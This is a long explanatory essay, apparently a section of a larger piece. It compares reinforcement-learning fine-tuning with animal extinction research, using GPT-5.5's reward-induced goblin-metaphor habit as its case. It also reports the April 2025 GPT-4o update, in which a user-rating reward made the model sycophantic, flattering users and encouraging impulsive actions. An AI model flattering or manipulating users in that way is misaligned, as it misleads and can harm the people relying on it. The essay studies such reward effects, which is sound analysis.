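OpenAI doesn't say whether the old reward was still active during some or all of GPT-5.5's reinforcement learning, so the model isn't clear evidence that the habit survived the loss of its reward. The reward may have kept strengthening the habit, the supervised examples may have passed it on, or both.

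Changing a model's prompt is faster than retraining the model, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt that Codex gives GPT-5.5 before the user's request. Willison (2026) quoted the instruction on his blog the day before OpenAI's report appeared. It forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. According to Gizmodo, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* calls it a workaround.

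An instruction like this changes the model's context but not its weights. OpenAI published a short command that starts Codex without the goblin lines, for users who want the creature metaphors back. If the habit returned when a user ran the command, that would not be spontaneous recovery, because no extinction had taken place.

### Why the fall in GPT-5.4 is not extinction

OpenAI published a chart of how often the two words appeared in ChatGPT, averaged over a week. Mentions fell for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and OpenAI attributes the drop to retiring the Nerdy personality. Retiring it changed the mix of prompts, although the drop resembles the decline of a behaviour after its reward is withdrawn.

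The published shares are enough to estimate how large a drop this could cause. If everyone who had used Nerdy now received answers that mentioned goblins as rarely as everyone else's, goblin mentions across ChatGPT would fall by about 66% without any change to the model's weights. The real figure would depend on what those users asked for afterwards, since someone who liked the Nerdy style might request it in their own words. A fall of this kind would not show how the model would respond if it received the old prompt again.

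OpenAI has not published goblin counts for a model that had the habit and was then trained further without the reward. It also both removed the reward and filtered the training data, and has not reported a run with only one of these changes. If a later model didn't use goblin metaphors, we therefore couldn't tell which change had worked.

Removing the reward might have done little on its own. ChatGPT's training uses many reward signals, for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. The goblin rate would probably not have fallen unless one of the remaining signals favoured plainer language or a KL penalty pulled the model towards a version that used fewer goblin metaphors.

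Even a reward that favoured plain answers could take a long time to eliminate the habit, because it was already rare outside Nerdy. If every Nerdy response had contained one goblin, the other responses would have averaged about one goblin per 78 responses. In the one-logit example, the fall from 1% to 0.1% is as slow as the fall from 99.9% to 99%, because by then the model seldom produces the behaviour. Data filtering doesn't have this problem, because the developer can search for the words directly.

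A successor trained from scratch, with the reward gone and the examples filtered out, might never acquire the habit. That would be a good outcome for users, but it would not be extinction, because the model would never have had the habit.

#### Testing from outside

A rare habit that depends on context is hard for outsiders to measure. *Goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes trying to elicit the goblin habit by sending short prompts to several GPT models, ten times each. The prompts included requests for a creature beginning with G, a favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", and topics for a conversation about fantasy and adventure.

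GPT-5.5 didn't mention a goblin in any of its 30 answers to these prompts without a system prompt, or in another 30 with the Codex instructions. The older GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" in 13 of 20 attempts at the two word questions without a system prompt. The post's author took the results as evidence that reinforcement learning wasn't the cause, and leaned towards the explanation that coding personas sometimes bring out a weak state.

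The results don't conflict much with OpenAI's account. The habit was using creatures in metaphors, and a one-word answer to a quiz question can't contain a metaphor. The fantasy prompt was closer to ordinary conversation, but if the true rate were 1%, there would be about a 90% chance of seeing no goblins in ten answers. One commenter, who had asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humour and told it that they liked the goblins, reported seeing them in every other turn.

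#### Later models

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a goblin count for any later model. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, joked that GPT-6 would have "extra goblins". Several newer models have come out since, up to GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi reviewed in November 2026 in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. It's unclear whether any of them kept the habit. Fewer complaints would be weak evidence that it had gone, since an instruction in the prompt can also stop a model from mentioning goblins.

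### The GPT-4o rollback

A year before the goblin report, OpenAI dealt with another unwanted behaviour by reverting to an earlier model. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. So a behaviour can increase because its own reward grows or because the reward opposing it loses influence.

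OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says it was still testing new fixes after the rollback. The rollback replaced the changed weights with older ones. OpenAI could have observed whether the sycophancy faded if it had instead continued training the updated model without the ratings.

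Reverting to an earlier model is quick and has a predictable result, but it also discards the update's other improvements, which in this case included changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. The goblin habit would have been harder to remove this way because it had grown over several generations, and OpenAI would have had to return to a model older than GPT-5.1 to avoid the rise it measured.

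Flattery was still a problem for OpenAI in late 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) describes a 29 October update to GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, meant to make its answers shorter and less flattering. The new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures. OpenAI's note on the update included no comparative results for flattery, so outsiders can't tell how much the update reduced it.

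## What animals do when reward stops

The public record on the goblin habit doesn't include a test of extinction, but psychologists have run such tests on animals for about a century. Some of their experiments use *Pavlovian* conditioning, in which a signal such as a tone precedes food or a shock regardless of what the animal does. In *operant* conditioning, the animal gets food only if it acts, for example by pressing a lever. Policy-gradient training resembles operant conditioning because the reward depends on what the model does, but much of the classic evidence on how extinguished behaviour returns comes from Pavlovian experiments.

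### The decline

The psychologist B. F. Skinner got his first extinction curve by accident. According to his autobiography, the pellet dispenser jammed while a rat was pressing a lever for food. The rat kept pressing without reward, and Skinner returned to find a smooth curve on the recorder. In experiments like this, pressing falls gradually towards the *operant level*, the rate before any training. This rate may be above zero because an untrained rat sometimes presses a lever while exploring. A KL penalty similarly returns a behaviour to its rate in the reference model.

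Bouton, Todd and colleagues (2011), in *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior*, trained 32 hungry rats to press a lever that delivered a food pellet every 30 seconds on average. After five daily half-hour sessions, they stopped the food but left the lever in place, and pressing fell steeply over the next four sessions. In *Dopamine and Calcium Dynamics in the Nucleus Accumbens Core during Food Seeking*, rats that had pressed a lever for pellets and a light pressed far less after six sessions without either. They also pressed less on a second lever that had never done anything.

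Rats stop pressing when nothing they do in the box earns food any longer, whereas GRPO without a KL penalty would leave the behaviour unchanged if all reward were withdrawn. One likely reason for the difference is that the rats' case isn't quite total withdrawal, because pressing takes effort and resting or grooming may be worth something to a rat even when the experimenter gives no food for it. A language model gets no reward for a plain ending unless the scorer awards it.

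Animals also react to the missing food itself. Anselme and Güntürkün's review, *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild* (2026), describes how dopamine neurons briefly fire less when a predicted reward fails to arrive. In policy-gradient fine-tuning, an outdated baseline produces a similar negative signal, but it applies equally to every answer.

### Bursts and variety

When a response stops producing its reinforcer, it sometimes increases before it declines. In *Basic and applied research on extinction bursts*, Fisher, Greer and colleagues (2022) call this temporary increase an *extinction burst* and say that earlier estimates of its prevalence vary widely.

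The best-known estimate of how often extinction bursts occur comes from people in treatment for behaviour disorders. Lerman and Iwata (1995), in *Prevalence of the extinction burst and its attenuation during treatment*, found a burst in 24% of 113 data sets. Bursts seemed less likely when therapists combined extinction with other procedures. Muething and colleagues (2024) found the same percentage in 108 clinical records, according to Behaviorist Book Club, a website that summarises research for therapists. These figures depend on how a burst is defined. *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules* notes that Lerman and Iwata counted a burst only if the behaviour exceeded its highest level during reinforcement, which may make bursts look rarer than they are.

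Animals in operant experiments also show bursts. In *Intravenous fentanyl self-administration in male and female C57BL/6J and DBA/2J mice*, mice pressed significantly more in the first of seven sessions without the drug than they had before, and much less by the last.

Part of an extinction burst can come from the procedure. Seitz, Stolyarova and Blaisdell (2024), in *Inhibitory Stimulus–Response Associations Influence the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect*, gave four pigeons 20-second trials in which each rewarded peck brought three seconds of grain. By the end of training the birds pecked about three times per rewarded trial, so they spent about nine seconds eating and pecked in the other 11. At the same pace, they would make five or six pecks in a 20-second trial without food. This can't be the whole explanation, because the birds showed no burst to one of the cues that no longer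 led to food.

When reward stops, animals can briefly respond more than before, and Adam's leftover momentum can also briefly strengthen a model's behaviour. In animals, however, Anselme and Güntürkün report that these bursts mostly follow continuous reward and that other sources of reward can abolish them.

Extinction also makes behaviour more varied, which may matter more for the comparison with fine-tuning. *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats* describes rats given a row of levers, where only the middle one delivered food. During training, most of the unrewarded presses were on the levers next to it. When the food stopped, the rats spread their presses more widely.

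This variety gives a new reward more alternatives to strengthen. Anselme and Güntürkün give the example of therapists who extinguished hitting in young boys. Other behaviour, such as playing with toys, could then emerge, and the therapists could reinforce it. Under GRPO, by contrast, a run of unrewarded jokes doesn't make a saturated policy more varied.

### Recovery after a pause

Pavlov trained dogs to salivate to a metronome by following the sound with meat powder, then extinguished the response by sounding the metronome without the powder. After a break of minutes to hours, the metronome made the dogs salivate again. He concluded that extinction had inhibited the response without removing what the dogs had learned.

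Another Pavlovian experiment, by Quirk, varied the delay between extinction and testing. According to *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, separate groups of rats learned a fear response, went through extinction and then spent between 0 and 14 days in their home cages before the test. Rats showed more fear after longer delays.

Results in people are less consistent. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* includes one study in which the delay made no difference and another in which recovery was weaker after four weeks than after one day. Rescorla (2004), in *Spontaneous Recovery*, called the evidence on what determines spontaneous recovery sparse and mixed. He suggested that recovery is so common because it has several causes.

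Spontaneous recovery occurs in operant conditioning too. Behaviorist Book Club's *Greater reinforcement rate during training increases spontaneous recovery* reprints the abstract of a 2018 study by Thrailkill and colleagues, who rewarded pigeons and one child at different rates. Behaviour rewarded more often took longer to extinguish and was more likely to return after a break. Recovery usually weakens each time extinction is repeated, but Anselme and Güntürkün cite work in which rats still showed it after more than a hundred extinction attempts.

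A saved language model can't recover in this way, because its weights don't change in storage and it gives the same probabilities two weeks later. Time could affect it only through the prompt, for example if the prompt contains the date. Some psychologists explain recovery in animals similarly, by treating the passage of time as a change of context.

### A change of place

Bouton and colleagues tested renewal in four operant experiments. Their contexts were sets of boxes that differed in smell, appearance and flooring. One set smelled of pine cleaner and had striped walls, while another smelled of lemon. Each rat learned to press in context A, went through extinction in A or another context, and then had two ten-minute tests, one in the extinction context and one in a different context. Neither test included food, so any extra pressing came from the change of context.

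| Learned in | Extinguished in | Tested in | Rats that pressed more than in the extinction context |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | 16 of 16 |
| A | A | B | 16 of 16 |
| A | A (4 sessions, second experiment) | B | 13 of 16 |
| A | A (12 sessions, second experiment) | B | 14 of 16 |
| A | B | C | 15 of 16 |

Renewal was largest when rats returned to the place where they had learned to press. Their pressing rose more than tenfold, compared with a 67% rise for rats that went through extinction in A and then moved to B. Tripling the number of extinction sessions reduced pressing overall but did not measurably weaken renewal.

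The second and fifth rows are more informative. A policy with a separate joke rate for each context would also show renewal on a return to A, but separate rates would not explain extra pressing in a context where the animal had never earned food for pressing. That extra pressing requires the original learning to carry over to new contexts better than the extinction does.

Bouton and colleagues also tested whether rats press again in A simply because they associate the place with food. One group received four extra half-hour visits to A, without food or a lever, for every extinction session in B. All 16 of these rats still pressed more in A at the test, as did all 16 rats without the extra visits. Other rats spent only a quarter as many sessions in A, but with the lever available, and greatly reduced their pressing there. This fits the policy-gradient account, in which training in a context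 can directly weaken a behaviour only if the learner still produces it.

Renewal does not always occur outside the original context. Bouton and colleagues cite three earlier operant studies that found none when learning and extinction took place in the same context. In *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding*, 12 rats that had learned to expect a reward after a signal responded less when they moved to a new context after extinction.

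### Free rewards and retraining

An extinguished behaviour can also return when the animal receives the old reward without having to earn it, which psychologists call *reinstatement*. *Oxytocin Differentially Affects Sucrose Taking and Seeking in Male and Female Rats* uses a typical operant design. Rats learn to press for sucrose and then go through at least seven days of extinction, until they press no more than 20 times a session on two consecutive days. The experimenter then gives them some sucrose without requiring a press and counts how often they press. Anselme and Güntürkün describe rats that had stopped pressing for cocaine during extinction and started again after a single injection.

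A cue can have a similar effect. The rats that had worked for pellets and a light pressed more when the light returned, even though no food came with it. The light came on once without a press, but after that their presses turned it on, so the light itself may have acted as a small reward.

Free reward should not revive a habit under plain REINFORCE, because it rewards every answer equally. A language model might still respond to a reminder of jokes in its prompt, but that would be an effect of context.

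The procedure that produces *resurgence* is closer to something a developer might do. An animal's first response is extinguished while a second one earns reward. When the second stops earning reward too, the animal often returns to the first. Bouton and colleagues suggest that this is a form of renewal, because the loss of the second reward creates a new context. A developer could do the same to the joking assistant by rewarding summaries until the jokes disappear and then withdrawing that reward too. Under GRPO without a KL penalty, the assistant would keep writing summaries. With a penalty, the joke rate would return to the reference rate, which might be higher than the rate after selective withdrawal.

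Animals often relearn an extinguished response much faster than they first learned it. In *Contextual and Temporal Modulation of Extinction*, Bouton, Westbrook and colleagues list this rapid reacquisition, along with renewal, reinstatement and spontaneous recovery, as evidence that extinction depends on context. Relearning is not always fast, and Bouton and Swartzentruber published a paper on slow reacquisition in 1989. The fast cases resemble the grammar-trained networks that quickly relearned their deleted rules while their internal representations were still intact.

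Most researchers conclude that extinction mainly adds new learning, which holds best in the context where it took place, and leaves much of the old learning intact. Bouton, Maren and McNally (2020), in *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of pavlovian and instrumental extinction learning*, conclude this about both Pavlovian and operant extinction. If a behaviour returns without retraining, some of the original learning must have survived, but not necessarily all of it. *The Role of the Entorhinal Cortex in Extinction* raises the possibility that more intense extinction can erase the original learning. When rats that had learned to avoid a shock spent longer in the same situation without shocks, spontaneous recovery was hard to detect.

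### Behaviour rewarded only some of the time

Behaviour that was rewarded only occasionally usually lasts longer after the reward stops than behaviour that was rewarded every time, a result known as the *partial reinforcement extinction effect*. Seitz and colleagues tested it in four pigeons, using coloured rectangles that signalled when pecking a key might be rewarded. After 12 daily training sessions, the birds stopped pecking more slowly for a colour that had been rewarded on 25% of trials than for one that had always been rewarded. But the effect disappeared for another 25% colour, where the researchers had removed the key on unrewarded trials so that the birds never pecked it without reward. With so few birds this is weak evidence, and bursts of pecking on the first day of extinction exaggerated the later decline for the two colours that extinguished faster. The effect can also reverse.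 Seitz and colleagues discuss an experiment by Nevin in which pigeons went through repeated cycles of training and extinction. The birds showed a small partial reinforcement extinction effect on days 2 to 5 and, as Seitz and colleagues read the results, the opposite by days 75 to 125. Thrailkill and colleagues also found that more frequent reward made behaviour *more* persistent.

The one-logit policy doesn't reproduce the usual effect. Starting from a joke rate of one half, 108 units of training raise it to 99% if every joke earns a point, but only to about 95% if a quarter of them do. If summaries then earn the point instead, the joke rate takes 108 units to fall back to one half in the first case and 27 in the second. The occasionally rewarded habit fades sooner because it starts extinction at a lower joke rate. If both habits started at the same rate, they would fade at the same speed.

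### Why animals might keep trying

Anselme and Güntürkün argue that bursts and relapses make sense in the wild, where food that runs out in one place may come back later or turn up elsewhere. In their account, losing a reward prompts an animal to try harder, try again later or try something different. Psychologists often call bursts and relapses paradoxes because they gain a rat nothing in a box where the food has stopped for good.

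The effects of extinction seen in the laboratory resemble behaviour in the wild. Bumblebees and hummingbirds return to flowers they have emptied, timing their visits to when the nectar is likely to have returned, which resembles spontaneous recovery. When European badgers don't find food quickly, they switch from digging with one foreleg to digging faster with both, much like an extinction burst. Persistence after partial reward would suit predators that usually fail, such as spotted hyenas, which succeed in about 30% of hunts, and leopards, which succeed in 14% to 38%.

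These parallels make the argument plausible but don't prove that natural selection produced the laboratory effects. Some of the parallels are also inexact. Anselme and Güntürkün acknowledge that the evidence for renewal in the wild is less clear, because a change of context there, such as the arrival of a predator, matters to the animal in its own right. Foraging animals also choose when to leave a patch, and usually leave when food becomes scarce, before it runs out.

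If the argument is right, animals show these effects because they have a history of living with food supplies that recover. REINFORCE and GRPO have no such history, and their update rules include no mechanism for checking later whether a missing reward has returned.

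## Which learning rules reproduce animal extinction and recovery

Psychologists have their own learning rules for animals, and the best-known one predicts extinction where plain REINFORCE predicts none. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published it in 1972 for Pavlovian conditioning. Each signal, such as a tone, has an association $V$ with the outcome that follows it. After every trial, the rule changes $V$ in proportion to the *prediction error*, which is the difference between what happened and what all the signals present had predicted together:

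$$\Delta V = \eta\,\Big(\lambda - \sum V\Big)$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 if food arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and $\eta$ is a learning rate. Suppose training with a single tone has raised $V$ to 0.9, $\eta$ is 0.2, and the food then stops.

| Trial without food | Predicted food | Error | Association afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | −0.90 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.72 | −0.72 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −0.58 | 0.46 |
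| 10 | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0.10 |

The animal expects more food than it gets, so the error is negative and the association shrinks. If the strength of the response follows $V$, the response fades too, even if no alternative response is rewarded.

The rule describes short-term extinction well enough to be useful. *KChIP4a is a Biophysical Amplifier of Inhibition in Atypical Dopamine Neurons* compares two genetic groups of mice using a version of the rule with separate learning rates for positive and negative errors. According to the same paper, the rule can't reproduce spontaneous recovery or renewal.

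### Where the likeness to a baseline ends

REINFORCE's moving-average baseline follows the same equation as $V$ for a single signal. Each reward moves the baseline a fixed fraction of the way toward that reward's value. When all reward stops, the baseline therefore declines along the same curve as the tone's association.

The joking habit is in the logit, not the baseline, and the logit updates caused by an outdated baseline cancel on average. In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, by contrast, a negative error always lowers the association itself.

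The two rules also predict differently shaped declines. Rescorla-Wagner extinction is fastest on the first trials, when the prediction is most wrong, whereas behaviour under a saturated policy declines slowest at first, even under selective withdrawal. In the rats whose lever pressing fell steeply in the first few sessions, the decline looks more like the Rescorla-Wagner curve.

### Why the association can't recover by itself

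The rule changes $V$ only on trials. If the animal spends two weeks in its home cage without trials, $V$ does not change, so the rule predicts no spontaneous recovery.

It also keeps no record of how $V$ reached its current value, so an extinguished tone is almost the same as a new one. With a learning rate of 0.2, raising $V$ from zero to 0.9 takes 11 trials, and raising it from the 0.10 left after extinction takes 10. Animals often relearn much faster than that.

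The Rescorla-Wagner rule can, however, reproduce renewal, because the surroundings can count as a signal too. Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022) explain that under this rule, the surroundings during extinction become a safety signal, which prevents the original association from disappearing completely. Suppose a tone has an association of 1 with shock, the box where extinction takes place has an association of 0, and both change at the same rate. Each tone without a shock lowers both by the same amount until they add up to zero, with the tone at 0.5 and the box at −0.5. The error is then zero and learning stops. In a different box with an association of 0, nothing cancels the tone's remaining 0.5, so the response partly returns.

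A policy can do something similar if some of its weights are shared between contexts and others are specific to one context. Suppose the joking assistant's logit is its starting value plus a shared part and a context-specific part, which both learn at the same rate. The assistant starts with a joke rate of 1% in every context. The developer then rewards jokes in casual conversation until the rate there reaches 99%, and later uses selective withdrawal to bring the rate on tax questions back to 1%.

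| Stage | Casual conversation | Tax questions | A third context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| After rewarding jokes in casual conversation | 99% | 50% | 50% |
| After extinction on tax questions | 91% | 1% | 9% |

Extinction on tax questions removes only half of the shared part, because the rest of the change occurs in the part specific to tax questions. The assistant jokes often when it returns to casual conversation, and somewhat more than before in a context it has never trained on. Bouton and colleagues' rats also pressed the lever more in both cases.

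The example doesn't reproduce their other result, though. All 16 rats that learned and stopped pressing in the same box pressed more when they moved to another. In the example, if extinction takes place in casual conversation itself, both parts return to zero and the joke rate is 1% everywhere. A language model might also show this kind of renewal, because it has far more than two relevant weights and they don't all learn at the same rate.

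### Models that recognise a new situation

*Reconciling reinforcement learning models with behavioral extinction and renewal* (Redish and colleagues, 2007) repairs the Rescorla-Wagner rule differently, by letting the animal decide that its situation has changed. It starts with temporal-difference learning, which applies prediction errors at each moment within a trial, much as PPO's critic does. Temporal-difference models treat extinction as unlearning value, but animals resume an extinguished behaviour too quickly for unlearning to be the whole explanation.

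Redish and colleagues therefore added a process that sorts what the animal observes into situations. When food stops, the simulated animal can treat this as a new situation with its own value. The old situation keeps its value, which determines behaviour again when the old surroundings return.

Walther, Diekmann and colleagues (2021), in *Context-dependent extinction learning emerging from raw sensory inputs*, later ran this model on a simple maze task. Some simulated animals never stopped choosing the formerly rewarded arm, and the rest changed their behaviour on the first unrewarded trial. Walther and colleagues considered neither pattern biologically plausible. They also objected that the model needs explicit labels for cues and contexts, whereas a real animal has to identify them from what it sees.

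#### Latent causes

In *latent-cause inference*, the animal identifies its situation by statistically estimating which latent cause is active, and it updates its expectations only for that cause. A latent cause is a hidden state of the world that produces what the animal observes, such as "this box is dangerous at the moment".

In the version by Song, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference*, the probability of each cause before an observation is proportional to

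$$\text{old cause } c:\;\; \sum_{j \in c} e^{-k(t - t_j)} + b \qquad\qquad \text{new cause:}\;\; \alpha$$

The sum covers earlier trials assigned to that cause, at times $t_j$, so a cause becomes more probable if it was active often and recently. The constant $b$ keeps every previous cause possible no matter how long ago it was active, and $\alpha$ is the weight of a new cause. The model multiplies these weights by how well each cause predicts the observed tone and shock. Within each cause, the model learns by the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

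Song and colleagues simulated an experiment by Gershman and colleagues with the model. Rats first heard three tones that each ended with a shock, and a day later they heard 24 more tones under one of three procedures. In standard extinction, none of these tones came with a shock. In gradual extinction, tones 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15 came with shocks, so shocks became rarer. In a reversed version, tones 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15 came with shocks, so shocks became more frequent before they stopped. The experimenters then measured how much of each tone the rats spent frozen in fear.

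With the paper's parameter values, three tone-shock pairings raise the predicted chance of a shock under the dangerous cause from 0.05 to 0.79. In standard extinction, the model assigns the harmless tones to a separate, safe cause, so the dangerous cause's predicted chance stays at 0.79. In gradual extinction, the model assigns all the tones to one cause, and the predicted chance of a shock under that cause falls to about 0.07 by the end of the session.

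Spontaneous recovery depends on how the probabilities change over time. A day after standard extinction, the safe cause dominates because it is much more recent than the dangerous one. After 30 days, the recency terms have faded, leaving a weight of 0.1 for each old cause and 0.2 for a new one. The dangerous cause therefore has a probability of about a quarter before the tone sounds. The real rats showed no significant return of fear after one day but a clear return after 30.

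#### What the simulations matched and missed

Song and colleagues compared fear at the final test with fear at the end of extinction. Gershman and colleagues tested some rats after 30 days and others a day after two shocks without a tone, a reinstatement procedure. The overall pattern was the same in both tests.

| Procedure | Real rats | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard extinction | More fear | More fear |
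| Gradual extinction | Little change | Less fear |
| Gradual, reversed | More fear | Little change |

The model ranks the procedures correctly but predicts too little fear after both gradual ones. An earlier latent-cause model inspired the experiment but couldn't explain why gradual extinction worked better than its reverse. Song and colleagues added assumptions until their model could, and adjusted its parameters to match the results, so its success is weaker evidence than a correct prediction made in advance would be.

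They then removed the assumptions one at a time. Without the dependence on time, spontaneous recovery disappeared. When they replaced the Rescorla-Wagner rule with a count of shocks, the two gradual procedures became equivalent, because both contain five shocks. The model also has to keep only its most probable explanation between sessions. When it kept several, fear barely returned after the reversed procedure.

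The remaining assumption is that a rat repeats its last response 70% of the time, whatever it now expects. This produced something like an extinction burst. When the shocks stopped, freezing still lagged behind what the rats had learned, so it rose briefly before it fell. Song and colleagues mention that change may also look gradual because individual animals often switch abruptly but at different times, and averaging across the group smooths out the switches. That also weakens the comparison above between the shapes of extinction curves.

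Other experiments mostly support the model. In one, nine extinction trials spread over three sessions led to less recovery than nine in a single session. The model reproduced this, but only after the researchers lowered $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 0.05. In an experiment by Rescorla, however, gradual extinction was less effective than standard extinction at preventing reinstatement. Song and colleagues suggest that the reminder shocks, at 0.5 milliamps instead of 3, were too weak to remind the rats of danger.

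#### Why a language model can't do the same with its reward

A rat experiences the missing food and can use it as evidence that the situation has changed. A language model in ordinary policy-gradient training gets no such evidence, because the scorer rates each answer after the model has finished it, and the reward changes only the weights and doesn't appear in the next prompt. The puzzle-world agents described earlier could infer that the key no longer worked because a failed key produced a visible message, but an assistant whose jokes stop earning points sees the same prompts as before.

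Withdrawing a reward gradually should therefore have a different effect too. In Song and colleagues' account it weakens the original association, whereas in normalised GRPO it gives the model more training in the habit. Suppose only jokes earn reward, and the developer lowers it from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.1. Normalised GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in each group, so a group with both jokes and other responses gives the same advantages at every stage. Jokes keep becoming more common until the reward reaches zero, and then the policy stops changing. If the developer instead rewards a shrinking share of the jokes, the average update still favours joking as long as some jokes earn reward.

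### Policy gradients as models of animal behaviour

The models so far learn to predict reward or shock, and behaviour follows from those predictions. Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021), in *Value-free reinforcement learning*, propose policy gradients as a simpler model of operant behaviour. An animal might directly adjust its tendency to press a lever, without first learning how much pressing is worth. Their review concludes that this explains some recent behavioural and neural findings more simply than value-based models do.

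*Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) objects to calling policy-gradient methods value-free, because they need value estimates to learn even though they can choose actions without them. The objection seems right for the methods used here. REINFORCE with a baseline keeps an estimate of expected reward, and GRPO computes one for each group. Neither uses the estimate to choose an answer, so a fall in the estimate doesn't by itself reduce joking.

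Two studies have fitted policy-gradient rules to the behaviour of mice. One of them, *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, compared a REINFORCE-type rule with a value-learning model that had the same number of free parameters. The REINFORCE-type rule fitted the behaviour of nine mice significantly better as they learned to collect a reward that followed a signal. The comparison covers only acquisition, so it doesn't show which rule would describe extinction better.

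*Inferring learning rules during de novo task learning* fitted a more flexible rule to mice that were learning to choose between left and right. In simplified form, each weight changes by

$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla_w \log \pi(y \mid x) - q\,w + \text{noise}$$

The term $-q\,w$ represents forgetting and has the same form as weight decay in an optimiser. It makes preferences decline steadily when no action earns reward, which REINFORCE alone does not do. With an illustrative $q$ of 0.01, a preference would lose half its strength in 69 unrewarded trials. The weight decay used in fine-tuning is far too weak to have this effect.

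Forgetting could even produce spontaneous recovery if what the animal learned in extinction faded faster than what it learned before. In the example with tax questions, extinction leaves the shared part of the logit at +2.3 and the tax-specific part at −2.3. If the tax-specific part halved during a break and the shared part stayed the same, the joke rate on tax questions would rise from 1% to about 3%.

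### Simulated agents that show renewal

Walther and colleagues trained artificial agents from scratch on a task adapted from a rat experiment. The agent moves through a virtual T-shaped maze using only camera images. Reaching the end of either arm earns 1 point. In the learning phase, the light is red and the left arm earns 10 extra points. In the extinction phase, the light is white and the left arm no longer earns the extra points. In the third phase, the light is red again, still without the extra points. Each phase lasts 300 trials.

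The agent is a *deep Q-network*, which predicts the total reward that will follow each action and usually takes the one with the highest prediction. In these simulations, it chose at random 30% of the time. It also stored its last 5,000 experiences and kept training on random samples of them.

The agents kept choosing the left arm for about 50 trials after the light changed, and then the preference gradually faded. When the red light came back, they chose the left arm about 59% more often than at the end of extinction. Untreated rats in the original experiment had roughly doubled their choices of the rewarded arm. The agents also showed renewal under a light they had never seen, and more of it when that light resembled the original red.

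#### Why these agents stop and a policy might not

Extinction in this maze makes the two arms equally rewarding. A deep Q-network loses its preference for the left arm once it learns that the arm's value has fallen to match the right arm's. A policy gradient would not change this preference on average, because its average update depends on the difference between the rewards, which is now zero. For the same reason, it would not change how often an assistant jokes, on average, if a correct answer earns one point with or without a joke.

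Kappel and Cheng (2025), in *Global remapping emerges as the mechanism for renewal of context-dependent behavior*, repeated the experiment in a more detailed maze with 238 positions. The left arm earned 20 points at first, and the maze contained no reward in the extinction phase. Agents lost one point per step, and unsuccessful trials ended after 400 steps. The agents' preference again faded and then returned with the original light, but it didn't return if the light had stayed the same throughout. If every unrewarded trial had run to the time limit, agents would have lost 400 points on each, so GRPO would have given them all an advantage of zero and the preference would have remained.

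When Walther and colleagues reduced random exploration, these agents kept following the learned path during extinction, so there was little extinguished behaviour to renew later. A saturated policy similarly stops producing the alternatives it would need to learn from.

#### The role of stored experience

Renewal depended on the agents' memory. Walther and colleagues reduced the memory from 5,000 experiences to 150, so it held no record of the first phase by the time extinction was under way. These agents more quickly stopped choosing the left arm and showed no renewal. Kappel and Cheng also found that renewal depended strongly on replay.

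The likely reason is that replay makes the network represent the two situations differently. At the end of the first phase, the agents' higher layers represented red-lit and white-lit views similarly, because the task had not required distinguishing them. During extinction, agents with a full memory trained on rewarded red-lit trials and less-rewarded white-lit trials together, and their representations of the two separated. In agents with a small memory, the new learning overwrote the old.

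Walther and colleagues also mention a model by Ludvig and colleagues that adds replay to the Rescorla-Wagner rule and reproduces spontaneous recovery in simulation. Presumably, replayed memories of rewarded trials rebuild the association.

Policy-gradient fine-tuning normally has no such replay, so it resembles the agents with a small memory. This suggests fast extinction and little renewal, but those agents started from random weights and had seen only one kind of light when extinction began. A pretrained language model already represents tax questions and casual conversation differently, so it may not need replay to keep its behaviour in the two contexts separate.

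### A comparison by effect

The next table gives each update rule's predictions for the joking assistant. The last column adds a correctly implemented KL penalty. The predictions assume that the reference model rarely jokes and never changes, and that the optimiser has no effects of its own.

| Effect in animals | REINFORCE | GRPO | With KL anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | Total withdrawal: none on average. Selective withdrawal: yes | Total withdrawal: none. Selective withdrawal: yes | Yes. After total withdrawal, to the reference rate |
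| Burst | None on average | None | None |
| Spontaneous recovery | None | None | None |
| Renewal | Possible after selective withdrawal | Possible after selective withdrawal | Possible after either kind of withdrawal |
| Reinstatement by free reward | No average change | No change | Return to the reference rate |
| Rapid reacquisition | None in the one-logit model | None in the one-logit model | None in the one-logit model |
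| More persistence after partial reward | No | No | No |

The entry for spontaneous recovery is the most certain because it doesn't depend on the algorithm. Once the weights are fixed, the behaviour can come back only if the input changes or training resumes. The animal models that reproduce spontaneous recovery all change either the input, as Song and colleagues' model does by including elapsed time, or what the animal has stored, through replay or forgetting.

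A burst could still come from parts of training that the table omits. Adam's leftover momentum can strengthen a habit briefly, and an outdated PPO critic can do so for longer. Neither resembles the repetition that causes the rise in Song and colleagues' simulation.

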